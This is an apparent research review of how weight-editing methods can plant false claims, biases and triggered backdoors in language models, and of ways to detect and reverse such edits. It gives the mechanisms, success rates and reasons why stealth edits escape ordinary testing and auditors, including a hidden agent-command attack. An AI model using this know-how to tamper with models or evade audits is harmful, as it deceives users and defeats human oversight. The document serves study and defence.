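The gates solve much of the specificity problem. On about a million tokens of Wikipedia text, the combined model made exactly the same predictions as the unmodified one. No rank-one edit to a shared matrix could be expected to match that. The tradeoff is that the modules depend on how a task is worded. An early module for tracking shuffled objects made no errors on its own practice variants but scored 25% to 31% when the sentences had a different structure. Later versions did much better, after the agent's manual included a warning about such changes. For three of the five kinds of module, including multiplication, the manual also contained designs that had worked in earlier sessions, so those results are better evidence of how reliably an agent can build a known design than of whether it can invent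 one.

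## How can the same mechanism insert hidden behaviour?

The formula that edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not depend on whether the new answer is true or why someone wants it. In the two-number example, the value $(1,3)$ could lead to a corrected capital city or a false medical claim, and the edited matrix would be the same. The content is determined earlier, when the editor searches for a value that makes the chosen words likely, and the editor can choose any words.

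CounterFact, the field's main test set, consists of false statements, so ROME's high efficacy on it shows that the method inserts falsehoods well. Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that direct editing could be abused for "adding malicious misinformation, bias, or other adversarial data to a model".

De Cao and colleagues had given a similar warning a year earlier, but argued that editing can also reduce harm by letting people correct a model once they discover a problem. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* adds that an edit can introduce damaging information that was never in the training data, so a search of that data wouldn't find it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also warns that long sequences of edits could build up changes that are hard to detect or reverse.

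High specificity is the main virtue of a factual edit, but it also makes a malicious edit hard to detect. An edit shifts the layer's output for other keys by only a fraction of the full correction. If that fraction is close to zero for nearly all text, the model behaves as before in nearly all conversations and on nearly all tests. The penalty that preserves the model's general description of the subject likewise makes a factual edit more specific and a malicious one harder to detect. An edit that changes only what a model says about one medicine could correct an error or insert a false claim.

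### False claims in answer to ordinary questions

In the simplest misuse, someone edits a false claim into the model, which then repeats it to anyone who asks, without needing a trigger. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* on five chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3, two versions of Mistral, Alpaca and Vicuna. They compared ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and in-context editing, which works only through the prompt.

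Chen and colleagues' dataset, EditAttack, has 868 commonsense falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and 100 long-tail falsehoods that use rare technical terms from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics. One long-tail falsehood is that osteoblasts, which form bone, impede myelination, the growth of the sheath around nerve fibres. The experiments used 100 falsehoods of each kind. Besides efficacy and generalisation, they measured portability, here mostly whether the model still gives the false answer when the question uses another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

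The table shows the percentage of questions to which the models gave the false answer, averaged over the five models. Each cell lists efficacy, generalisation and portability, in that order.

| Method | Commonsense falsehoods | Long-tail falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74 / 49 / 50 | 65 / 48 / 16 |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 60 / 45 / 49 | 51 / 37 / 32 |
| In-context editing | 92 / 77 / 85 | 89 / 83 / 53 |

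Before editing, the models almost never gave the false answer to the standard question. Afterwards they usually did, despite safety training against such falsehoods. A model can't refuse an edit, because an edit isn't a request. In-context editing worked best, but it requires control of the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights, so we can learn little about altered weights from its scores.

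Chen and colleagues conclude that commonsense falsehoods are easier to insert than long-tail ones. For ROME, this depends on the model and the measure. Efficacy on Llama 3 was 90% for commonsense claims and 52% for long-tail ones, but on Alpaca and Vicuna it was slightly higher for long-tail claims. Generalisation was nearly the same for both kinds. The clear difference was in portability, which was 50% for commonsense claims and 16% for long-tail ones.

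The editing mechanism suggests one explanation. "Vaccines" and "immunizations" probably appeared in many similar contexts in the model's training data, so the two words may produce similar keys, while a rare term and its everyday description may not. Some of the long-tail questions were also poor substitutes for the originals. For example, after an edit about tachyons, the portability question asked what "hypothetical particles" decay into, but that phrase could refer to many other particles.

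These success rates come from favourable conditions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) instructed every model to reply with a single word or short phrase, according to the extended version of *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*. Earlier tests showed that success rates can fall sharply when a model has to write a full answer and decide where to stop. Some of the reworded questions also favoured the false answer. For example, one asked what vaccines are "claimed" to contain. Even before editing, Llama 3 gave the false answer to 10% of the reworded commonsense questions.

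### One biased sentence and many biased answers

Chen and colleagues also inserted stereotypes. They took 127 short scenarios from BBQ, a standard test of social bias, each with a question that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. In one, a girl and a boy join a maths class, and the model has to give the gender of the poor performer. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but the edit makes the model answer "female".

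After ROME edits, the five models gave the inserted answer to between 88% and 96% of the questions about gender and between 82% and 100% of those about race. Some models had often given that answer before any edit, and Alpaca had given the stereotyped answer on gender 76% of the time. When the questions were reworded, two of the edited models gave the inserted answer on gender only 24% of the time, but every model still gave the inserted answer on race at least 85% of the time.

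The more surprising result is for questions unrelated to the inserted sentence. Chen and colleagues edited one biased sentence at a time into Llama 3 and measured its bias score, the percentage of unanswerable questions to which it gave a definite answer. Each row after the first averages five separate ROME edits.

| Subject of the inserted sentence | Gender | Race | Religion | Sexual orientation | Disability |
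|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 63.8 | 29.6 | 68.0 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
| Gender | 86.4 | 51.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| Race | 89.6 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| Religion | 86.4 | 50.4 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 69.6 |
| Sexual orientation | 81.6 | 44.4 | 73.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| Disability | 74.4 | 43.0 | 69.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 |

A single sentence about gender raised the score on race by more than 20 points, which Chen and colleagues call a "catastrophic" loss of fairness. Fine-tuning had similarly large effects, while in-context editing changed the scores by only a few points.

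The edits in this experiment may have made Llama 3 more likely to guess in general, without giving it a new prejudice about each group. Every edit replaces "unknown" with a definite answer, and the scoring rule counts any definite answer as biased, even one that contradicts the stereotype. Consistent with this interpretation, sentences about race raised the gender score more than sentences about gender did, and sentences about disability lowered the disability score while raising the race score.

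Guessing at people's failings without evidence still makes a model worse, and one edit was enough to cause this change. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The dataset has only 25 to 27 scenarios for each type of bias, so one answer moves a score by about four points. According to the extended version, scores on race questions also varied widely depending on the sentence inserted, with standard deviations of 12 points for sentences about gender and 15 for sentences about race.

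### What a stealth test measures

To find out whether anyone would notice such an edit, Chen and colleagues gave the edited Llama 3 four general tests: yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), factual questions (NaturalQuestions), school mathematics (GSM8K) and textual inference (NLI). They ran the same tests after ordinary edits that corrected the model's errors.

| ROME edit | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
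|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 35.8 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| False claim | 61.1 | 35.2 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| Biased sentence | 62.0 | 35.9 | 99.6 | 85.4 |
| Correction of an error | 59.9 | 35.9 | 99.4 | 84.8 |

The scores barely changed, and the largest drop followed the well-meant edits. This is expected, since the formula is the same for a lie and a correction. These tests therefore can't distinguish a malicious edit from a harmless one.

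Passing these four tests is also weak evidence that an edit is hidden. The mathematics score is the same implausible 99.6% that appeared in the Behavior Editing results, so that test probably measures very little. The other three cover general knowledge and inference, which a change to one fact should hardly affect. In Chen and colleagues' own bias test, however, the race score rose from 29.6 to 51.1 after an edit using one sentence about gender. Someone who had the original model and ran that test on both versions would have had good reason to look further.

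### Reasoning from a planted falsehood

A false fact does more damage if the model also draws conclusions from it. To measure this, *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines several existing datasets, including EditAttack, BehaviorBench and two sets of multi-hop questions.

The table shows the percentage of inserted facts that the edited models recalled and the percentage of multi-hop questions they answered in line with those facts. Figures in brackets are for the unedited models.

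| Model and method | Inserted fact recalled | Multi-hop question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 100.0 (23.7) | 21.0 (15.6) |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 92.0 (24.0) | 16.1 (15.0) |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 86.1 (27.5) | 24.3 (21.5) |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 85.6 (28.4) | 21.5 (20.3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 98.9 (22.8) | 18.3 (16.7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 99.7 (22.9) | 16.1 (15.3) |

The edits almost always planted the fact but hardly changed the conclusions, even though a question counted as answered if the model got any one of several wordings right. Mao and colleagues write that malicious editing can "reliably induce incorrect or unsafe reasoning", but their multi-hop results for ROME and MEMIT don't support this. In-context editing affected the conclusions more, raising Qwen2.5's multi-hop score from 16.7% to 46.5%.

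A model can score low on the multi-hop questions here either by giving the original true answers or by giving wrong answers that don't follow from the edit, so a low score doesn't show that its other answers stayed correct. The overfitting described earlier makes such wrong answers quite likely. Chat models that write out their reasoning may also carry a falsehood further into related answers, as they did with ordinary edits.

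Edits seem to carry over to related questions more often when the change is plausible. After ROME edits that reflected real events, such as a change of officeholder, Llama 3 correctly answered 45.6% of the related multi-hop questions, compared with 21.0% after counterfactual edits. Mao and colleagues suggest that models incorporate an update more readily when it fits their existing knowledge. This agrees with the work on belief depth, but the questions about real events were also easier, since three quarters of them needed only two steps, compared with 38% of the counterfactual ones.

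*EditRisk-Bench* offers stronger evidence about side effects. ROME left only 42% of Llama 3's answers unchanged on questions that the edit wasn't meant to affect, and MEMIT left 37%. Yet after five edits in a row, scores on the four general tests that Chen and colleagues used fell by at most 1.3 points. A model can therefore get many nearby facts wrong while its general scores look normal. Mao and colleagues' figures for biased edits are identical to those of Chen and colleagues, including the margins of error, so they don't independently confirm the stealth result.

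They also tested GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 and concluded that more capable models are no safer. But they edited these two models only through the prompt. A capable model that goes along with a false statement in its prompt is following instructions, which doesn't show how it would behave with altered weights.

### Backdoors as edits

A backdoor is harder to detect than a planted falsehood, which anyone can elicit by asking the right question. The backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only normal behaviour. The usual way to create one is to train the model on many examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response.

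*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats inserting a backdoor as an editing problem. Since an edit links an internal state to an output, the trigger can take the place of the subject and the unwanted response that of the object. Unlike a fact about one subject, though, a trigger has to work whatever the surrounding text is about, and that text changes the key. Li and colleagues therefore had to adapt the method, and needed 15 examples for each backdoor where ROME needs one for a fact.

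They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on four tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence, classifying news, completing a factual statement, and writing a reply with a positive or negative tone. When the trigger was present, the models gave the unwanted response in nearly 100% of cases on the first three tasks and about 96% on the fourth.

The next table compares the resources needed for editing with those needed for three training-based methods on the classification tasks, where all three also succeeded at least 98% of the time. The last two rows show the models' scores on CoQA, an unrelated test of answering questions in a conversation.

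| | Unedited model | BadEdit | Training-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples used | – | 15 | 67,349 |
| Time, GPT-2 XL | – | 2 minutes | 1.3 to 2.3 hours |
| Time, GPT-J | – | 6 minutes | 3.7 to 4.8 hours |
| CoQA, GPT-2 XL (%) | 44.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 to 37.9 |
| CoQA, GPT-J (%) | 55.6 | 55.5 | 40.2 to 44.1 |

The often-quoted figure of two minutes applies to the smaller model, and much of the time saved comes from using fewer examples. When Li and colleagues gave one of the training-based methods the same 15 examples, it took only 200 seconds on GPT-2 XL. But the resulting backdoor worked 74% of the time, and the model's CoQA score fell by about a quarter. So the advantages of editing were mainly reliability and less damage to the rest of the model.

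Even that advantage could be smaller than it looks, because better-run fine-tuning might close some of the gap, as it did for factual edits. The comparison in *BadEdit* also doesn't include LoRA, which might do less damage than the methods tested.

The evidence for "no side effects" is also thin. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-2 XL judged sentiment correctly only 57.8% of the time, both before and after the edit. That is little better than guessing on a task with two possible answers, so the model had little skill to lose. The test with examples in the prompt is more informative, because accuracy was 86.1% before the edit and did not change. Outside the four target tasks, Li and colleagues checked only CoQA and zsRE, neither of which would detect a change in, for example, the model's programming or its judgement of risky requests.

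Three of the four tasks also required only about a word of output, and the fourth measured only the tone of a reply. Qiu, Ma and colleagues argue in *MEGen* that earlier backdoor research focused on yes-or-no tasks, which leads people to underestimate the danger in models that generate open-ended text. They propose an editing-based backdoor that affects such text.

A backdoor doesn't need a locate-and-edit formula either. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents put working backdoors into small open vision-language models by editing their weights directly, without training.

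### Why an easily edited model is easily tampered with

These experiments show that hidden edits can work, but they don't explain what makes a model vulnerable to them. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical answer for one class of edits.

Some edits change the response to a single prompt. The edit adds a detector that switches on only when the model's internal state is very close to the one that prompt produces. When the detector is off, the edit has almost no effect. Such an edit can correct one known error or plant one response for an attacker. In both cases, the important quantity is the chance that another prompt switches the detector on by accident.

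This chance depends on how spread out the model's internal states are. Take two prompts at random, and let $x$ and $y$ be their states, scaled to length one. Let $P_{\text{near}}$ be the probability that $x$ and $y$ point in nearly the same direction, where the detector's threshold determines what counts as near. Sutton and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension of the states as

$$n = -1 - \log_2 P_{\text{near}}$$

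The intrinsic dimension $n$ is low when random prompts often produce similar states and high when they almost never do. The vectors may have thousands of entries, but the states usually occupy far fewer independent directions, and Sutton and colleagues typically found that $n$ was well below the length of the vectors.

Their theorem states that the probability of a random prompt setting off the edit, $P_{\text{on}}$, is at most

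$$P_{\text{on}} \;\le\; 2^{-\frac{1}{2}(1+n)} = \sqrt{P_{\text{near}}}$$

Two independent random prompts both set off the detector with probability $P_{\text{on}}^2$. When that happens, both states lie close to the trigger's state, so they must also lie fairly close to each other. Therefore $P_{\text{on}}^2 \le P_{\text{near}}$, where $P_{\text{near}}$ is the probability that two random prompts have nearby states.

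For example, if one in a million pairs of prompts has states this close, $n$ is about 19, and the probability that a random prompt triggers the edit is at most one in a thousand. If $n$ rises to 39, this upper limit falls to about one in a million.

The proof doesn't depend on the content of the response, so the same number that guarantees a harmless correction of one error also guarantees that an attacker's edit will stay inactive in ordinary use. Sutton and colleagues conclude that models which are easier to edit are also more vulnerable. A developer can't make a model less vulnerable by changing how spread out its states are without also making it harder to edit.

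A second theorem shows that if the attacker picks the trigger at random from a sufficiently varied set, any prompt a tester tries is similarly unlikely to activate the hidden behaviour. Trying many prompts is therefore a poor way to search for such an edit.

Sutton and colleagues checked the theory on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which isn't a transformer. They corrected 1,000 errors from each of CounterFact and zsRE, one at a time. In much of each network, virtually no other prompt in the dataset set off the detector. Edits were less selective where the intrinsic dimension was low, as the theorem predicts. To simulate attacks, they also planted several hundred single responses, which had little effect on the models' other output.

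The theorem's upper bound applies only to prompts drawn at random from a chosen source, so it doesn't cover a user who happens to ask something very close to the trigger. The bound also depends on how accurately $n$ is estimated. In one analysis, Sutton and colleagues estimated $n$ from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which form about 200 million pairs. That sample is too small to show that near pairs are much rarer than one in 200 million, so it can't support a bound much below one in 14,000.

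The guarantee also doesn't extend to ROME or MEMIT. Their updates have no threshold, so they affect almost every input to some degree. Sutton and colleagues therefore doubt that such a guarantee is possible for either method. This fits the measured side effects, including "loud facts". People could notice a malicious ROME edit to a well-known subject through these side effects, because they mention the subject often. With a backdoor, the spillover stays hidden unless the trigger appears.

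### When a shallow edit is enough

The earlier tests showed that edited facts are often shallow. This shallowness can't be relied on to prevent hidden behaviour, because it matters much less for some purposes than for others.

| Property of an edit | Correcting a fact | Spreading a falsehood | Planting one hidden response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works when the question is reworded | needed | needed | not needed |
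| Changes the conclusions that follow | needed | helpful | not needed |
| Works in reverse | needed | helpful | not needed |
| Leaves other answers alone | needed | needed to avoid notice | needed to avoid notice |

The shallowness of an edit is a handicap for someone spreading a falsehood. A follow-up question may produce an answer based on the original fact, and the contradiction could expose the edit. But many users ask only once, and an answer that vaccines contain microchips misleads them even if the model can't reason from the claim.

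Locate-and-edit methods work best when they tie one internal state to one short output, which is all a hidden response requires. Average success rates can also understate the danger, because someone who tampers with a model can test an edit first and discard it if it fails, while a maintainer needs almost every correction to work.

The harm one response can do depends on what the model is connected to. In a chat window, a planted response is one bad answer, but Sutton and colleagues point out that if a model can run code or write to a database, a single response could install a virus or delete data, and the owner might mistake this for an ordinary error. Such a command can be short, so an attack limited to short outputs, as in most of these experiments, could still do serious harm. However, the simulated attacks changed only text responses to factual prompts. They didn't test an agent with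 real tools, which may have permission checks or need human approval before acting on the model's output.

The small size of the test models is a more serious gap. *BadEdit*'s main experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both several years old, and the other weight edits in this section were made to models with at most 8 billion weights. In 2024, Chen and colleagues named a 70-billion-weight Llama model as their next step, but the version of their paper published in 2026 still covers the same five small models.

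Neither ROME's formula nor the stealth-edit theorem requires a model to be small. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning edits to a 72-billion-weight model also show that size alone doesn't prevent someone from planting short answers. A model's architecture can still make edits fail, as happened with AlphaEdit on Gemma 2. For the largest open-weight models, the case that hidden edits would work therefore rests on theory and harmless edits, not on direct tests of misuse.

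## Can a tampered model be recognised and repaired?

A well-made hidden edit leaves almost all of a model's answers unchanged, and the theorem by Sutton and colleagues implies that trying more prompts is a poor way to find one. But the edit must change the weights, so defenders can look for it there. How much they can find depends on what they have besides the altered model.

| What the defender has | What the defender can do |
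|---|---|
| The altered model and the original weights | Subtract one from the other and examine the difference |
| The altered model and a list of facts to check | Classify each fact as edited or unedited |
| The altered model and the location of the edited matrix | Infer the inserted answer, or remove the edit |
| The altered model and a list of facts known to be edited | Reverse those edits and keep the others |
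| The altered model alone | Look for weights that are unusual in models of its kind |

### Subtracting the original weights

In the two-number example, a ROME edit changed the matrix from $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ to $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&2.6\end{pmatrix}$. A defender who has both can subtract the original from the edited version:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&1.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\end{pmatrix}$$

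A ROME edit adds the product of one column and one row to a single weight matrix, so the difference between the edited and original matrices has rank one. In GPT-2 XL, the rank of such a difference could be as high as 1,600. If the difference in one matrix had rank one and every other weight in the model were unchanged, that would point strongly to a ROME edit.

The column $(0,1)$ gives the direction in which the edit moves the layer's output. ROME's formula makes the row proportional to $C^{-1}k$, where $k$ is the key, so multiplying the row by $C$ recovers the key's direction. Here $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the product is $(1.6,\,1.6)$, which points in the same direction as the key, $(1,1)$. Anyone with the model can estimate $C$ from ordinary text.

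Subtraction doesn't give the key's length, because doubling the row and halving the column leaves $D$ the same. To find the subject, a defender could run many names through the model and look for the one whose key is closest to the recovered direction. Multiplying $D$ by that key gives $(0,2)$, the full change in output, and asking the altered model about that name should reveal the new answer.

Individual edits are harder to recover from a batch. If MEMIT inserts 100 facts, the weight difference in each edited layer has a rank of up to 100. The defender can work out the space the keys span and test whether the key for a given name lies in it, but can't identify the individual keys from the difference alone.

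Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, call it trivial to determine whether a model has changed when the original weights are available. That is true, but many downloaded models differ from their originals for innocent reasons. Suppose someone fine-tunes the edited model, and this adds a small change to the same matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.4&1.6\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.1\\0.05&0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-0.1\\0.45&1.7\end{pmatrix}$$

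The difference from the original now has rank two. A defender can still estimate the edit's row with singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by size. Here the sizes, called singular values, are 1.76 and 0.12. The row of the larger piece is proportional to $(0.26,\,1)$, close to the $(0.25,\,1)$ that the edit alone would give.

The edit is still readable in this example because it is much larger than the change from training. With heavier training, the largest pieces would come from the training, and the edit would be one smaller piece among many or spread across several.

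A low-rank change isn't proof of tampering either. Merging a LoRA into a model also adds one, usually in many layers. Another common source is "abliteration", which removes the internal direction linked to refusing requests. Uploaders usually project that direction out of the weights, which changes each affected matrix by a rank-one amount. Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Hunt*, count over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Some have millions of downloads. Users expect these models to differ from the originals, so a backdoor could go unnoticed among the changes.

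A defender can also study what the changes do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared what activates each MLP neuron in a fine-tuned model, and what it adds to the residual stream, with the same neuron in the base model. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the models.

### Checking suspect facts

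A defender without the original weights can check whether the model processes a particular fact unusually. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested this early, with edits by ROME, MEMIT, MEND and a later hypernetwork method, MALMEN. For each fact, the researchers gave the edited model a reworded prompt and recorded its internal state in the last layer and its 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple decision rules, on only 126 facts, half of them edited.

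The table shows the classifier's F1 scores in percent. The same procedure scored between 46% and 50% on the unedited models.

| Editing method | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.6 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 74.2 | 74.5 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 72.5 | 53.6 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 70.4 | 67.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

ROME's edits are easy to detect because the overfitting described earlier makes the model unusually confident in the inserted answer. MEND's edits are harder to detect because they also raise probabilities for facts that nobody meant to change.

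After training on ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the classifier also scored 95% on edits to an instruction-tuned version of that model. A defender could therefore make practice edits to a public base model and use them to train a classifier for a fine-tuned version with unknown edits. For ROME, a classifier trained on one of the two sets of facts also worked on the other, with F1 scores of 83% to 91%, but for MALMEN one of the scores fell to 7%.

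This approach requires the defender to know which editing method to expect and which facts to check. Claims about vaccines are obvious ones to check, but few people would think to check whether osteoblasts impede myelination. The tests also made detection look easier than it would be in practice, because they counted only edits that had made the new answer the most probable one, and half of the facts in each test were edited. In a real model, nearly every fact would be unedited, so even a few false alarms per hundred facts could outnumber the true detections.

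Detecting an edit doesn't show whether it was harmful. Li and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to distinguish factual updates from four harmful types of edit (misinformation, bias, offensive content and misleading advice) and from unedited facts. The classifiers' F1 scores averaged 74.5% across 92 experiments with four models. The best classifier for Llama 3.1 8B still misclassified about 14% of cases when the edits were made with a restricted form of fine-tuning.

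Much of that success may come from the content of the answers rather than from traces of editing. On Qwen2.5 7B after the same kind of edit, the highest score, 82.1%, came from a classifier that used only the text, without internal states or probabilities. Recognising offensive answers is useful, but an ordinary filter for harmful text can do that too. Li and colleagues didn't test ROME or MEMIT, so their figures apply to other editing methods.

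### Reading the inserted answer from the weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, removed the need for a list of suspect facts. Their method, EditScope, is designed to recover the inserted answer, such as "Paris", directly from the edited matrix.

In one study, researchers put an edited matrix into a model and gave it a fixed, meaningless input of five invented tokens. They then trained the other weights in the same layer until the model responded with the answer the edit had inserted. Since the input never changed, only the edited matrix could indicate which answer to give. They trained on 600 matrices, each with one edit, and then tested the model on matrices it hadn't seen.

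For ROME edits, it named the inserted answer in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. For kinds of relation absent from its training, the range was 87% to almost 100%. Youssef and colleagues attribute this success mainly to the same overfitting, which is strong enough that the model gives the inserted answer even without a question.

EditScope finds only the object of the edited fact, not the subject. Youssef and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the relation. The defender must know which matrix the attacker edited and have a good idea of the method.

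A larger problem is that all 600 training matrices are edits of the original matrix. A defender who could make them would already have the original and could simply subtract it from the tampered one. A defender without the original would have to make training edits on top of the unknown edit, which the main experiments don't test.

### Removing an edit without the original

Youssef and colleagues' method for reversing edits comes closer to working from the altered model alone. It applies singular value decomposition to the edited matrix and deletes the largest components, on the assumption that a strong edit will be among them. It requires no training or information about the edited fact.

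In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece was almost the same as the ROME update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and deleting it alone reversed 87% of edits. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and deleting one piece reversed 5% of edits. The researchers therefore deleted up to 15 pieces. The table shows their best results over 310 edits and the EditScope results for familiar relations. An edit counts as reversed if the model predicts the same next word as the original model.

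| Model | Inserted answer inferred (%) | Edit reversed (%) | Inserted answer remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

A defender wouldn't know the best number of pieces to delete, but the exact number matters little above about ten. The more serious limit is that deleting an edit is easier than recovering the original answer. In GPT-J, for instance, the inserted answer remained in only 2.3% of cases, but in about another 18% the model gave neither the inserted answer nor its original one.

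The two-number example shows why. The edited matrix has singular values of about 2.64 and 0.99. Deleting the larger piece leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.97&-0.17\\-0.07&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

For the edited key $(1,1)$, this matrix returns about $(0.79,\,-0.05)$. Deleting the piece removed the inserted value, $(1,3)$, but also most of the original value, $(1,1)$, because the piece contained part of the original matrix as well as the edit. A real matrix has thousands of pieces, so losing a few does much less damage.

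Having the original helps even when the owner wants to keep some later training. In the fine-tuned version of the example, the defender can instead delete the largest piece of the difference from the original. The repaired layer then returns about $(1.09,\,1.00)$ for the edited key, compared with $(1,\,1.15)$ for a layer with the same fine-tuning and no edit.

Reversing every edit also removes the ones the owner wants, such as corrections of outdated facts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to reverse only chosen edits. They separate the largest pieces of the edited matrix, as Youssef and colleagues do, but don't delete them. Each piece is the product of a column and a row, and every number in that column and row gets its own gate, a multiplier between 0 and 1. Training sets the gates to shrink the numbers that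 matter for the harmful edits and preserve the rest.

Because the original model isn't available, Jiang and colleagues use a copy of the tampered model with all the largest pieces deleted as the training target. They move the repaired model's predictions towards the copy's, but only for the chosen facts. They also penalise changes at tokens other than the last token of the subject, which is where the editing methods they studied make their changes.

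When GPT-2 XL contained several ROME edits, deleting the pieces wholesale preserved the model's answers for only 21% of the edits that were meant to stay. The gated method preserved 74%, but a simpler baseline, which edited the chosen facts again, did better on this half of the task, preserving 85%.

This method assumes that someone has already identified the harmful edits by subject and relation, so the detector's errors carry over into the repair. Its target also only approximates the original model, and for some models the approximation is poor, as the Qwen2.5 result shows. Jiang and colleagues expect the edits to be separable only when their number is moderate.

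### Lazarus and its detector

All of these repairs concern edited facts. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether small weight changes could plant a hidden command in an AI agent, and whether anyone could find the change without the original model (*Lazare, veni foras*). Their attack, Lazarus, changed fewer than ten neurons to make a model write a short command when a trigger appeared in the text it was working on.

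The tests covered three open-weight models with 8, 27 and 31 billion weights, which extends the evidence beyond the small models used in most earlier work, including *BadEdit*. In the smallest, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the command appeared in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none of those without it. Success was lower in some other tests, including one of Qwen3.6-27B, where it was 83.7%. These figures come from the models' predictions on recorded tasks, so they don't measure how often a freely running agent would reach the trigger and carry out the command.

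Ordinary tests showed little sign of tampering. Without the trigger, the original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on a computer terminal, and each of two edited versions completed 37. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was 61.7% for the original and 57.5% and 60.4% for the edited versions. Someone without the original's scores would have no reason to suspect tampering.

The researchers then looked for evidence of editing in the weights. They collected 114 edited checkpoints, all variants of the same three models, and 103 unedited public ones. They gave each checkpoint separately to two AI auditors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint and could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about where to look.

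| Auditor and checkpoint | Judged edited (%) | Judged clean (%) | No decision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, edited | 72.8 | 0.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, clean | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, edited | 56.1 | 41.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, clean | 1.9 | 93.2 | 4.9 |

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents this as evidence that leading AI agents can identify such edits. They often can, but Opus judged 47 edited checkpoints clean. Astra never judged any checkpoint clean, so it avoided this error but also couldn't tell users when a model was unedited.

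AI agents also helped turn these inspections into an automatic detector. It combines five measurements of unusual neurons in one layer into a probability that someone edited the checkpoint. On checkpoints held out from its training, and without a clean reference model, it flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

Two of the five measurements came from studying how the AI auditors recognised edits. The other three came from the researchers' knowledge of the attack. *Lazare, veni foras* also reports how each group performed separately:

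| Measurements used | Edited checkpoints flagged (%) | Clean checkpoints flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the AI auditors | 91.4 | 32.3 |
| Three from knowledge of the attack | 80.0 | 9.7 |
| All five | 91.4 | 9.7 |

Without the measurements based on the attack, the detector would have flagged almost a third of clean models. A defender facing an unknown kind of edit wouldn't have those measurements. The edited checkpoints in the test also closely resembled those in the training set, since many differed only in the attack's settings. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector on only one family of edits.

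The false-positive rate is also uncertain. The test included only 31 clean checkpoints, and three false alarms among them are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 26%.

### Why most flagged models would be clean

Even if both rates are exactly right, a flagged model is probably clean when tampering is rare. Suppose that one checkpoint in 1,000 is altered and the detector scans 100,000 of them. It flags about 91 of the 100 altered checkpoints. It also flags 9.7% of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 9,690. The chance that a flagged checkpoint is altered is therefore

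$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.914}{0.001 \times 0.914 + 0.999 \times 0.097} \approx 0.0093$$

Assuming that one in 1,000 checkpoints has been tampered with, fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints are altered. The share is lower if tampering is rarer.

When tampering is this rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few more edits. At its measured rates, GPT-6 Astra would find 73 of the 100 altered checkpoints and wrongly flag about 970 clean ones, so about 7% of its alarms would be correct. That estimate rests on a single false alarm among 103 clean checkpoints, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

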